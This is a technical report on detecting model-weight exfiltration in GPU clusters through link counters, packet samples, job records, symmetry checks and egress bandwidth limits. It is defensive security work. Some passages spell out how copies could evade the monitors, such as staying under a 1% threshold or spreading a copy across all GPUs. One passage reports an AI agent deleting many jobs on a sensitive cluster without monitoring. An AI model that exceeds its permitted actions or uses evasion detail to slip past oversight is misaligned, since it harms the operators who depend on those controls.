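A traffic matrix is a table of how much each machine sent to every other machine. Estimating it from link totals is a form of network tomography, which *Traffic Rate Network Tomography with Higher-Order Cumulants* (2020) traces to the statistician Y. Vardi. The basic equation is

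y = Ax

where y lists the measured total on each link, x lists the unknown flows, and A is the routing matrix. In *Learning Based Methods for Traffic Matrix Estimation from Link Measurements* (2020), A has one row for each direction of a link and one column for each pair of sender and receiver. If every flow takes a single path, an entry is 1 when the flow crosses the link and 0 when it doesn't. No flow can be negative.

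Suppose servers 1 and 2 connect to one leaf switch, servers 3 and 4 connect to another, and a single link joins the two leaves. In an hour, servers 1 and 2 only send data and servers 3 and 4 only receive it. That leaves four possible flows, and the last four columns of this table are the matrix A:

| Link | Total (y) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 to its leaf | 5 TB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
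| Server 2 to its leaf | 3 TB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the leaves | 8 TB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf to server 3 | 6 TB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf to server 4 | 2 TB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Five equations should be enough for four unknowns, but the middle row is the sum of the two rows above it and also the sum of the two below it. Only three of the equations are independent, so many sets of flows fit. Here are two of them, along with an estimate explained below:

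| Flow | Case 1 | Case 2 | Gravity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 to server 3 | 5 TB | 3 TB | 3.75 TB |
| Server 1 to server 4 | 0 TB | 2 TB | 1.25 TB |
| Server 2 to server 3 | 1 TB | 3 TB | 2.25 TB |
| Server 2 to server 4 | 2 TB | 0 TB | 0.75 TB |

If server 1 holds a 2 TB model and server 4 belongs to another customer, Case 1 is harmless, but Case 2 could be theft of the whole model. All five counters have the same readings in both cases.

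The counters do limit how much one machine could have sent to another. Server 1 sent 5 TB and server 4 received only 2 TB, so server 1 must have sent at least 3 TB to server 3. Such limits are useful when few machines are active. In a busy cluster, the lower limit is zero for almost every pair, because the other machines usually receive far more than any one machine sends.

The number of unknowns also grows much faster than the number of counters. The 8,192 GPU ports in the running example form about 67 million pairs of sender and receiver but have only 16,384 send and receive totals. Links between switches add equations, but each one combines many flows. *Fast inference of ill-posed problems within a convex space* (2016) gives an example from Abilene, a real internet network with a direct link from Denver to Indianapolis. More than 15 other paths share that link, so its total is very poor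 evidence of how much traffic went from Denver to Indianapolis.

Estimation methods choose among the solutions by adding an assumption. The gravity model, often used for internet backbones, assumes that every sender divides its traffic among the receivers in the same proportions. The result, shown in the third column of flows, matches all five counters, but if Case 1 is true, it wrongly has server 1 sending 1.25 TB to another customer. The assumption is a poor fit for training because GPUs communicate with a few fixed partners. In an example from Liu and colleagues, each GPU in a 512-GPU job connects to only nine others.

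A traffic matrix from such a method can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence that a particular transfer took place. For that, the operator needs information that rules out the other solutions:

- **Packet samples.** At a sampling ratio of 1 in 800,000, Case 2 produces about 610 samples from server 1 to server 4, and Case 1 produces none. The samples put the flow at 1.84 to 2.16 TB, and server 4's counter caps it at 2 TB. Server 1 must then have sent between 3 and 3.16 TB to server 3.
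- **Partition keys.** If servers 1 and 4 share no partition and the switches enforce this, the flow between them is zero. The equations then have only one solution, Case 1. This is especially useful on InfiniBand, where packet samples may not be available.
- **Job records.** If the scheduler's log shows that servers 1 and 3 were training together while server 4 was running something else, Case 1 is more likely. But this assumes that machines only communicate within their jobs, and a theft would break that assumption.

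*Diffusion Models Meet Network Management* (2024) similarly combines link totals with direct measurements of some flows, and notes that both contain errors. Measuring every flow directly takes a lot of storage. For *The Nature of Data Center Traffic* (2009), Kandula, Sengupta and colleagues did so on 1,500 servers and collected about a petabyte in two months. They logged traffic in the servers' operating systems, so this method would miss RDMA traffic.

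### How packet spraying changes the matrix

Suppose each of the two leaves has two uplinks, one to each of two spine switches, and every flow takes a fixed path. If the flow from server 1 to server 4 takes the second uplink and the other flows take the first, the second uplink's counter would read 0 TB in Case 1 and 2 TB in Case 2, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Packet spraying sends half of each flow over each uplink, so the entries in A become 1/2. Both uplinks carry 4 TB in either case. On a leaf with 32 uplinks, the entries are 1/32 and all rows are the same, so the 32 counters provide no more information about the flows than one would.

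Spraying does make the matrix easier to write down, because the operator no longer has to know which path the switch chose for each flow. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for it. If a sender transmits d bytes through a network with s spines, and f of them have lost their link to the sending or receiving leaf, each remaining spine carries d/(s − f) bytes. A 2 TB copy across 16 spines puts 125 GB on each, or 133 GB on each of the other 15 if one is unavailable.

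A broken link can help identify the sender. If a leaf has no working link to a spine, none of the traffic that spine forwards came from that leaf. But broken links also make the shares harder to predict. *SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026) simulated two equal-sized flows from the same leaf, one able to use three spines and the other able to use four. When both ran at once, the four-spine flow sent most of its packets through the spine it had to itself. When it started first, it spread its packets more evenly. The correct entries in A therefore depend on when each flow started, which ordinary port totals don't record.

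### Predicting what a job should send

Training repeats nearly the same exchanges at every step, so an operator who knows how a job works can calculate its traffic in advance. The main thing to know is how the job divides its work among the GPUs. Large jobs usually combine three methods:

- In **data parallelism**, several copies of the model process different data and then average their gradients.
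- In **pipeline parallelism**, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers. It sends its results, called activations, to the group with the next layers, and later sends gradients back to the group before it.
- In **tensor parallelism**, several GPUs share the calculations within each layer. Avesani and colleagues count four all-reduces per layer in each round of processing. Because this is so much communication, operators usually keep it on NVLink inside one machine.

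The 8,192-GPU cluster trains 16 copies of a model with one trillion parameters. This example assumes that each copy's 512 GPUs form 64 pipeline stages, with one eight-GPU machine per stage. In each ten-second step, every copy processes 524,288 tokens (short pieces of text). Between layers, the model represents each token as 25,600 two-byte numbers, and each of a machine's eight GPUs sends an eighth of these numbers.

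| Traffic from one GPU | Calculation | Data per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging, as a ring all-reduce | 2 × (15/16) × (2 TB / 512) | 7.3 GB |
| Activations to the next stage | 524,288 × 25,600 × 2 bytes / 8 | 3.4 GB |
| Gradients to the previous stage | The same | 3.4 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Stays inside the machine | 0 GB |
| Total | | 14.0 GB |

GPUs in the first and last stages have only one neighboring stage, so they send 10.7 GB. The earlier figure of 7.3 GB per step covered only gradient averaging. Jobs often split their data into smaller batches to keep the pipeline busy. Avesani and colleagues explain that this changes the timing of the transfers but not the total amount sent.

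Packet headers add 0.6%, which brings the total to 14.1 GB per step, or 5.08 TB for the 360 steps in an hour. If the switch port receives 7.09 TB from the GPU in that hour, that is 2.01 TB more than expected, which matches the size of the stolen weights plus their headers.

The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the gradients' number format and where they are added up. If the job sends gradients as four-byte numbers instead of two-byte ones, each port sends an extra 7.3 GB per step, or 2.6 TB per hour, which is more than the size of the whole stolen model. If the switches add up the gradients using SHARP, each GPU sends 3.9 GB of gradients instead of 7.3 GB.

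Ratios from other jobs don't help much either. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that data-parallel traffic on the network was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model. In the example here, the two are almost equal because each copy of the model is divided among 512 GPUs, so each GPU has few gradients to average.

An operator can avoid some of these mistakes by using traffic from the first few steps as the baseline. However, if someone is already copying data during those steps, the baseline will include that traffic.

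The same knowledge lets an operator predict which GPUs each GPU will communicate with. With a single ring, a GPU in a middle stage sends data to one neighbor in the ring and to one GPU in each of the two neighboring stages. GPUs in real jobs may have more partners, but the list is still short. On a RoCE network, a sampled packet addressed to a machine outside the list is suspicious even if the port's total traffic looks normal.

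### Recovering a job's structure from its traffic

Cloud providers often don't know how their customers' jobs are organized, because customers keep the settings private. Two systems in commercial use infer this from the network.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on a large training platform that uses RoCE. The system reads flow records made from mirrored packets. Each record gives the flow's source, destination, size and time.

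LLMPrism first puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group. It then merges groups that cover exactly the same machines, because traffic between GPUs inside a machine doesn't pass through the network switches. It divides the traffic into training steps at unusually long pauses. Within a step, a pair of GPUs that exchanges flows of only one size is probably using pipeline parallelism, while a mixture of sizes suggests data parallelism.

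From one minute of records, LLMPrism found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the engineers confirmed them with the jobs' owners. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified the type of parallelism for every pair. Accuracy fell to 96% of pairs without a final step that corrects inconsistent labels. In another 1,024-GPU job, its timeline of each GPU's activity was within 0.3% of the times the training software recorded.

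LLMPrism isn't designed to detect theft and would probably mislabel it, because its only two labels for traffic between GPUs are both kinds of parallelism. But a flow between two separate jobs would also cause it to put GPUs from both jobs in one group. An operator who knows that the jobs belong to different customers could treat that grouping as an alarm.

SkeletonHunter, by Liu and colleagues, measures only how much data each adapter carries every second and does not use addresses. GPUs in the same position in different copies of a model have bursts of traffic at the same times, so the system groups adapters whose bursts have a similar rhythm. The groups must be nearly equal in size, and no group can contain two adapters from the same machine. The system uses small delays between bursts to work out the order of the pipeline stages.

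SkeletonHunter uses this structure to decide which connections to test with small probe packets. For a job with 2,048 adapters, this cuts the probes per round from about 60,000 to 2,600. It found 4,816 network failures in six months on a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs. Its reports were correct 98.2% of the time, and it missed 0.7% of the failures known to the engineers, who learned of some from customers' complaints. It correctly identified the faulty component in 95.7% of cases.

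These percentages measure how well SkeletonHunter finds faults, not how often its inferred groups are right. Liu and colleagues note that the groups may be wrong when a customer is only testing software or uses a new kind of parallelism. For security, the operator can use the groups as a list of each machine's expected partners without needing the customer's cooperation. The operator would still need packet samples to check whether a machine sent data anywhere else.

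### Detecting faults from missing bytes

In FlowPulse, each leaf switch calculates how many bytes should arrive from each spine during an all-reduce and reports a fault if the actual count differs by more than 1%. Krebs and colleagues tested it in a simulated network with 32 leaves and 16 spines, where one link silently dropped some of its packets. FlowPulse made no mistakes when the link dropped at least 1.5% of its packets, or at least 2.5% if the network already had other broken links.

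SpraySense, a later system from an overlapping team, checks one large flow at a time. The sender announces the flow's size, and the receiving leaf counts how many packets arrive through each spine. Krebs and colleagues built it on programmable switches and also simulated a 64-spine network. It detected 1.5% packet loss on one link within one training step of Llama-3 70B, and 0.5% loss within five steps.

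Large flows make this precision possible. If a switch sprays 100,000 packets at random over 32 spines, each spine gets about 3,125, with a typical variation of 1.8%. For the 488 million packets of a 2 TB copy, that variation is only 0.03%.

FlowPulse and SpraySense are unlikely to notice a theft, even with the sensitivity to notice 0.5% of missing data, because both deliberately ignore traffic they are not set to count. FlowPulse counts only packets that the training software has marked, and SpraySense counts only the announced flow. A thief's packets would normally be neither marked nor announced.

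An operator could instead subtract the marked bytes from the port's total and investigate the remainder. If a thief marked their own packets, the marked total would exceed the prediction. With a 1% threshold on a port that sends 14.1 GB per step, a thief could still take 141 MB per step without triggering an alarm and copy 2 TB in about 40 hours.

### Symmetry checks

Some comparisons don't require a prediction. Khashab and colleagues found that adaptive routing, the packet spraying in NVIDIA's switches, spreads traffic almost evenly across a leaf's uplinks. An uplink whose traffic differs from the others' usually indicates faulty hardware or a wrong setting. The team also compares traffic across rails and planes in this way.

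These checks are better at detecting faults than data theft, because adaptive routing spreads stolen data as evenly as training data. A 2 TB copy adds 62.5 GB to each of a leaf switch's 32 uplinks, so their traffic still matches. An adapter with four planes also divides the copy evenly among them.

The switches don't spray traffic that must arrive in order, but more than 97% of the traffic on the networks that Khashab and colleagues studied can arrive out of order. If a thief uses a program whose packets must stay in order, the whole 2 TB may cross one uplink and stand out.

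Comparing ports that do the same work is more promising. In the example job, the eight GPUs in a machine should send equal amounts, and so should the 16 GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different copies. The table shows what happens if someone steals 2 TB in an hour:

| Where the stolen data comes from | Uplinks of a leaf | Eight ports of one machine | Matching ports in the 16 copies |
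|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Even | One port 40% higher | One port 40% higher |
| All eight GPUs in one machine, equally | Even | Even | Eight ports 4.9% higher |
| All 512 GPUs in one copy, equally | Even | Even | 512 ports 0.08% higher |
| All 8,192 GPUs, equally | Even | Even | Even |

The last two thefts are almost impossible to detect at the sending ports, but a machine that collects all the data would still stand out from its counterparts.

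Broken links are a benign cause of asymmetry. If one of 32 uplinks fails, the other 31 each carry 3.2% more traffic. When a link fails elsewhere in the network, the switches may send less traffic toward the damaged part, so uplinks can carry different amounts for as long as the fault lasts. The operator should compare each uplink's traffic with its own expected share, as FlowPulse does.

### When the baseline fails

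Some changes affect only the timing of the traffic. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in training on tens of thousands of GPUs, some steps take more than twice as long as normal. Other jobs can also slow training down. In a test by Khashab and colleagues on ordinary Ethernet, background traffic from 16 other machines lengthened a training step from 0.74 to 1.18 seconds. This lowers the bytes per minute by 38% but doesn't change the bytes per step, so a baseline should count bytes per completed step.

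In mixture-of-experts models, traffic amounts vary because a GPU whose sub-network, or expert, is popular receives more data and sends more results back. Krebs and colleagues have not yet extended FlowPulse to this kind of traffic. Liu and colleagues show that each GPU in such a job communicates with only a small share of the others, so which GPUs communicate with each other is more predictable than how much data they exchange.

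Restarts are a bigger problem because they involve copying the model. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a report from Meta of more than 105 restarts, at an average of 1.25 incidents per day. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a restart can mean loading terabytes from remote storage, and stopping, finding the fault and resuming can take hours or even days. In the example job, 16 copies of the model load at least 32 TB of weights in total. An extra 2 TB copy would add about 6% to that total, with the same source and size as the legitimate copies. The job may also resume on different machines, which makes the old list of partners useless.

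Checkpoint writes are easier to account for because the operator can find out their size and schedule. If they cross the same ports as training traffic, the operator can add them to the predicted traffic for the steps when they occur. An unscheduled checkpoint, such as one taken before maintenance, should appear in the job's log.

In shared clusters, each uplink carries traffic from several jobs, and the mixture changes whenever a job starts or ends. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) treats job placement and interference between jobs as major influences on communication. Traffic totals at the machines' own ports are easier to interpret if only one job uses each port. But a job may not stay on the same ports, since *MonkeyTree* proposes moving running jobs to other GPUs to relieve congestion. Such a move has to transfer the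 model's weights to a new machine, as a theft would.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no training steps to count. Its traffic rises and falls with the number of users and the length of their requests. When demand grows, the operator may load the model's full weights onto more machines.

In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs trains the model while another runs inference to generate the answers it learns from. The training GPUs regularly send new weights to the inference GPUs. A 2 TB transfer between machines is therefore normal, so the operator has to check whether the receiving machine was supposed to get it.

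## What the data can show about a large copy

Suppose someone copies a 2 TB checkpoint from server A to server B over an 800 Gb/s RoCE network. A is part of a training job, but B belongs to no running job, so nothing on B should need the data. The checkpoint contains only the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, estimates that a full training checkpoint for a model of this size takes 15 TB, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state.

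### The receiver is idle

At full speed the copy takes 20 seconds. B's switch port normally carries almost nothing, so the copy is obvious in its counter, which rises by 2.03 TB, including packet headers. A's port sends the same amount on top of its training traffic.

If sampling is on, A's leaf switch also samples 1 in 800,000 packets, or about 610 in total. These samples identify both machines and give the copy's size to within about 8%.

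Combining the counter and the samples gives a more precise estimate than either does alone. If every sample addressed to B came from A, other machines may still have sent B up to 9.8 GB without producing a sample, and B's counter limits the total to 2.03 TB. A therefore sent between 2.02 and 2.03 TB, a range of 0.5% instead of 16%. This works only if the operator samples at every port that faces a machine.

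Fast telemetry would also show the timing of the copy. A histogram on B's port would count about 19.5 million one-microsecond measurements at or near full speed, a range in which it normally counts none. Streamed readings would show one unbroken block of traffic, but only if a streaming session was already running.

The switch logs probably contain no record of the copy, because no rule blocked it. The transfer is suspicious because the scheduler's log lists no job on B at that time, but an administrator may have been preparing B to replace a broken machine, or testing its adapter with a large file. B's login records and disks are the next places to look.

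### The receiver is busy training

If B is part of the 8,192-GPU job, its port receives about 42 GB of training data every 30 seconds. The copy raises one reading to 2.07 TB, 49 times the usual amount, so the copy still stands out in the counter data.

On a port that is busy 30% of the time, the copy can still roughly triple a 30-second reading, but it adds 1.9% to an hourly total.

Packet samples reveal a large copy more reliably because the collector can sort them by sender. If A isn't one of B's training partners, 610 samples from A stand out no matter how much B's partners send.

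If A is a partner, only the amount of traffic is unusual. A GPU that sends gradients to B produces about 800 samples per hour, and the copy raises that to about 1,410. The hourly count typically varies by 28 through chance alone, so the extra 610 samples are easy to detect. Over a week, the same 610 samples add only 0.5% to a total of 135,000, which is less than twice the typical chance variation. An operator who totals samples only once a week could therefore miss a copy that hourly counts would clearly show.

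### A restart reloads the same data

Weights also move between servers for legitimate reasons, most often after a failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that if each GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure every 30 minutes. At that rate, the example cluster of 8,192 GPUs has about four failures a day. MLCommons cites 419 failures in 54 days on the 16,000 accelerators that trained Meta's Llama 3, which is about the same rate per accelerator.

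*A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, by Lockwood for the storage company VAST Data, describes how training jobs restart. Some machines read a single copy of the checkpoint from storage and broadcast it to the rest. In the example job, 15 TB would come from storage and another 225 TB would move between machines to fill the other 15 copies of the model. A stolen 2 TB would add less than 1% to this traffic.

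The theft is easier to find at individual ports. Each GPU needs only 1/512 of the checkpoint, about 29 GB, so a port that receives 2 TB has taken in nearly 70 times its share.

This difference disappears if the restart software gathers all the weights on B before distributing them. B then receives the same 2 TB from A, with the same addresses and operation codes as in a theft, so the two look identical in both counters and samples. If the copy is part of a restart, the job's records should show that a machine failed, that B took its place, and that the job began loading a checkpoint at the time of the copy. Training also stops during a restart, so if the job's other ports keep sending their usual bursts, the copy isn't part of a restart.

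### InfiniBand without packet samples

On InfiniBand, B's port counter rises by 2.01 TB, but nothing directly identifies the sender, so the operator has to look for a matching surplus elsewhere.

In the example job, most ports send about 42 GB between readings, while A sends 2.05 TB. If only A's port sent more data than expected without explanation, and only B's port received more, A almost certainly sent the 2 TB to B. This inference depends on knowing how much data every other port should have carried. It fails if another pair of ports has a similar surplus in the same half-minute, unless enforced partitions rule out one of the pairings.

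### Twenty-three million tests a day

In all of these cases, the investigator already knows when to look, but a monitoring system has to test every reading. With 8,000 ports and a reading every 30 seconds, that comes to 23 million tests a day. If the test wrongly raises an alarm once in a million readings, the operator gets 23 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes one person's working day. If one real theft happens each year, about one alarm in 8,400 is genuine.

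Reducing this to one false alarm a month would require an error rate of about 1 in 690 million. If normal readings followed a bell curve, the operator would only need to raise the threshold from 4.8 to 5.9 standard deviations above the average.

Training traffic doesn't follow a bell curve. A restart changes the traffic on all 8,192 ports at once, so four restarts a day can produce nearly 33,000 unusual readings. The software can combine simultaneous alarms into one, but this could hide a real copy that happens at the same time. It could also wait for two unusual readings in a row, which would remove most chance alarms. But this would miss a copy that falls entirely within a single 30-second reading, and a 20-second copy has a one-in-three chance of doing so.

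A high fixed threshold catches some copies. In the example job, no port should receive 1 TB in 30 seconds, so an alarm set at that level would catch the full-speed copy and rarely go off otherwise. It would miss a copy at 30 GB/s, which takes a little over a minute.

### Rules about pairs of machines

A volume threshold has to separate unusual traffic from a normal level that keeps changing. Two machines with no reason to communicate normally exchange no traffic, whatever jobs they are running, so the operator can list which pairs may exchange data and treat all others as forbidden. While B has no job, its list might contain only management and storage servers.

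A single sample is then enough to trigger an alarm, so even a 10 GB copy would probably set it off. The example cluster generates about 3,500 samples per second, few enough for one ordinary server to check each against the list.

False alarms will still occur, but they come from errors in the list instead of chance. For example, a job may move to new machines before the list is updated. Fixing the error stops that alarm, whereas a volume threshold keeps producing chance alarms. The list should come straight from the scheduler, because nobody could update it by hand for thousands of machines.

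The operator can also enforce the list with access rules on Ethernet or partitions on InfiniBand. The switch then blocks the copy at its first packet, and the record of the blocked packet serves as the alarm.

Pair rules can't help when the two machines are allowed to communicate. Storage servers are the main difficulty, since almost every machine has a reason to contact them. The case for pair rules is also based on arithmetic so far, and nobody appears to have published false-alarm rates for either kind of rule on a working training cluster.

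### Where the copy leaves the back end

To take the copy on B out of the data center over the network, the thief has to move it from the back end into the storage or front-end network. These crossings matter most because they carry much less traffic, which makes it practical to log the traffic in detail and limit its speed.

Checkpoints account for most of the traffic to storage. Lockwood recommends 17 GB/s of write bandwidth per terabyte of checkpoint, assuming a job saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and takes one minute to write it. A 15 TB checkpoint then needs about 250 GB/s while it is being written and averages 25 GB/s over the ten minutes. The GPUs in the example job send each other about 11,400 GB/s on average, roughly 450 times the checkpoint average. In an analysis of 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production jobs, Lockwood likewise found that even trillion-parameter models need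 only a few hundred GB/s for checkpoints.

Writes are hard to check against a schedule. In Lockwood's telemetry from 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, 63% of the variation in the time between checkpoints has no identifiable cause, and users seem to choose the interval arbitrarily. To tell whether a 15 TB write was due, an operator has to get the checkpoint schedule from the job itself.

Reads are more predictable, and a thief who takes a checkpoint from storage has to read it. Across 733 restarts, Lockwood found one burst of reads at the start of a job and no regular reads afterward. A 2 TB read in the middle of a job is therefore worth checking. The telemetry covers only shared storage on clusters with more than 1,024 GPUs, so smaller clusters may behave differently.

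The front end's connection to the outside world is smaller still. Two 100 Gb/s uplinks carry 25 GB/s, while the cluster's 8,192 back-end ports can send nearly 33,000 times as much. A switch that sampled 1 in 2,000 packets on those uplinks would produce only about 8,100 samples per second. A 2 TB upload in ordinary 1,500-byte packets would yield about 685,000 samples, enough for the operator to estimate its size to within 0.24%. Firewalls can also log every connection.

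A limit on outbound bandwidth sets a minimum time for the theft, which is the size of the weights divided by the limit:

| Outbound limit | Most data that can leave per day | Minimum time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GB/s (two full uplinks) | 2,160 TB | 80 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 86 TB | 33 minutes |
| 100 MB/s | 8.6 TB | 5.6 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 864 GB | 2.3 days |
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 23 days |
| 100 kB/s | 8.6 GB | 231 days |

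A slower copy gives people more time to respond. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. The fastest are over before anyone can intervene. If a theft takes days or weeks, an incident-response team has a chance to stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

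The limit can't be lower than what legitimate work requires. Rinberg and colleagues note that data centers serving a model to users often have hundreds of gigabytes flowing in and out per day. If 500 GB of answers leave each day, the limit has to be at least 5.8 MB/s, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth would copy the 2 TB in four days. A site that only trains models has less to send and can set a much lower limit.

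### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top level of a scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. It describes security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out preliminary requirements as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

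The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network with no connection to the outside world. Training and inference both run inside an enclave, and each enclave must fit in a single facility.

Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Each organization sets its own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the model would take unacceptably long. This assumes the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. If it isn't, the organization needs other controls.

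The draft requires other measures against theft, including bandwidth accounting and monitoring, as well as traffic profile analysis, which compares the volume and type of traffic with what the organization expects. The underlying NIST control calls for regular tests in which staff try to get data out. The hardware limit is there in case all these measures fail.

Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model at several sites. The example job averages 2 TB of gradients every ten seconds, so it couldn't span two enclaves. To save bandwidth, an organization can process results inside the enclave and send out only what it needs, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

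The draft is less useful for pair rules. It includes a NIST control, AC-4, that covers flows between designated sources and destinations and mentions filtering packets by their headers. But the SL5 additions to AC-4 concern harmful data coming in from outside, so an operator would have to extend the control to pairs of machines inside the cluster.

### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced limits of this kind, called egress bandwidth controls. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests theft, security systems can block the traffic.

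Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as experimental and their first version as preliminary. The company planned to lower the limits until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into many of its systems. Introducing the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

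In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the limits first among ten notable controls, because they make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The protections as a whole aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company specifically. The August report also lists the limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in that report without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have exceptions.

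Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. In October, Anthropic said it had built prototypes of environments cut off from outside networks and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic's descriptions don't give the limit in bytes per second. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how long 2 TB would take to leave.

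### Prevention and internal monitoring

The main argument for prevention is that copying is fast. The copy from A to B takes 20 seconds, so it probably ends before anyone has read an alarm, and nobody can recall weights that have left the site. A hardware limit slows the theft even if nobody notices it, produces no false alarms, and doesn't depend on logs that an intruder may have altered.

Prevention makes legitimate work harder, though. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It built its later prototypes largely to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity.

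Internal monitoring covers movements that a limit at the boundary can't affect. In the SL5 design, A and B could be in the same enclave, so the limit wouldn't slow the copy between them. If B belongs to another customer, the theft is complete once the copy reaches B. Someone could also carry B's disks out of the building. If the thief still has to send the data out over the network, an alarm about the copy to B gives the operator a head start of up to 23 days with a limit of 1 MB/s.

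Internal records also help establish what happened. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an AI agent deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's monitoring didn't cover the agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A copy is even easier to miss than a deletion because it leaves the original in place.

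Anthropic is also expanding its internal monitoring. It can now observe more on individual machines. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders.

An operator who can't do everything at once should start with the limit, because it restricts the loss even when all monitoring fails. It also makes monitoring easier, because the operator has days instead of seconds to respond and can check an alarm against packet samples and job records before stopping a training run that may be worth millions of dollars.

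### What each source can establish

Apart from full captures, only packet samples contain any of the transferred data, and they hold just short fragments of it. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to encrypt what they send each other, which would make those fragments unreadable.

At most, the records show that no job needed the transfer or that nobody had approved it. They don't show intent, and they don't cover traffic that stays on the direct GPU links inside a server or, in some systems, inside a whole rack.

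For the 2 TB copy, the sources compare as follows:

| Source | Transfer occurred | Size | Endpoints | Operation | Content | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port counters | Yes | Exact total for the port | The machine on that port; its partner only by inference | Only with counters for each operation code | No | No |
| Subnet-manager and UFM event logs | Only blocked attempts | No | For some blocked attempts | No | No | No, but they show changes to permissions |
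| RoCE packet samples | Yes | Within about 8% | Both | Read or write | Fragments, if unencrypted | No |
| High-frequency telemetry | Yes, if already running | Total while it runs | Sometimes, by matching the timing | No | No | No |
| Job and scheduler records | No | Expected amount | Expected partners | No | Which checkpoint the job was due to load | Whether a job needed the data |
| Full packet capture | Yes, if already running | Exact | Both | Yes | Yes, if unencrypted | No |
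| Connection logs at the front end | Yes, if the copy leaves that way | Exact, if the log counts bytes | Inside machine and outside address | Usually only the type of connection | No | No |
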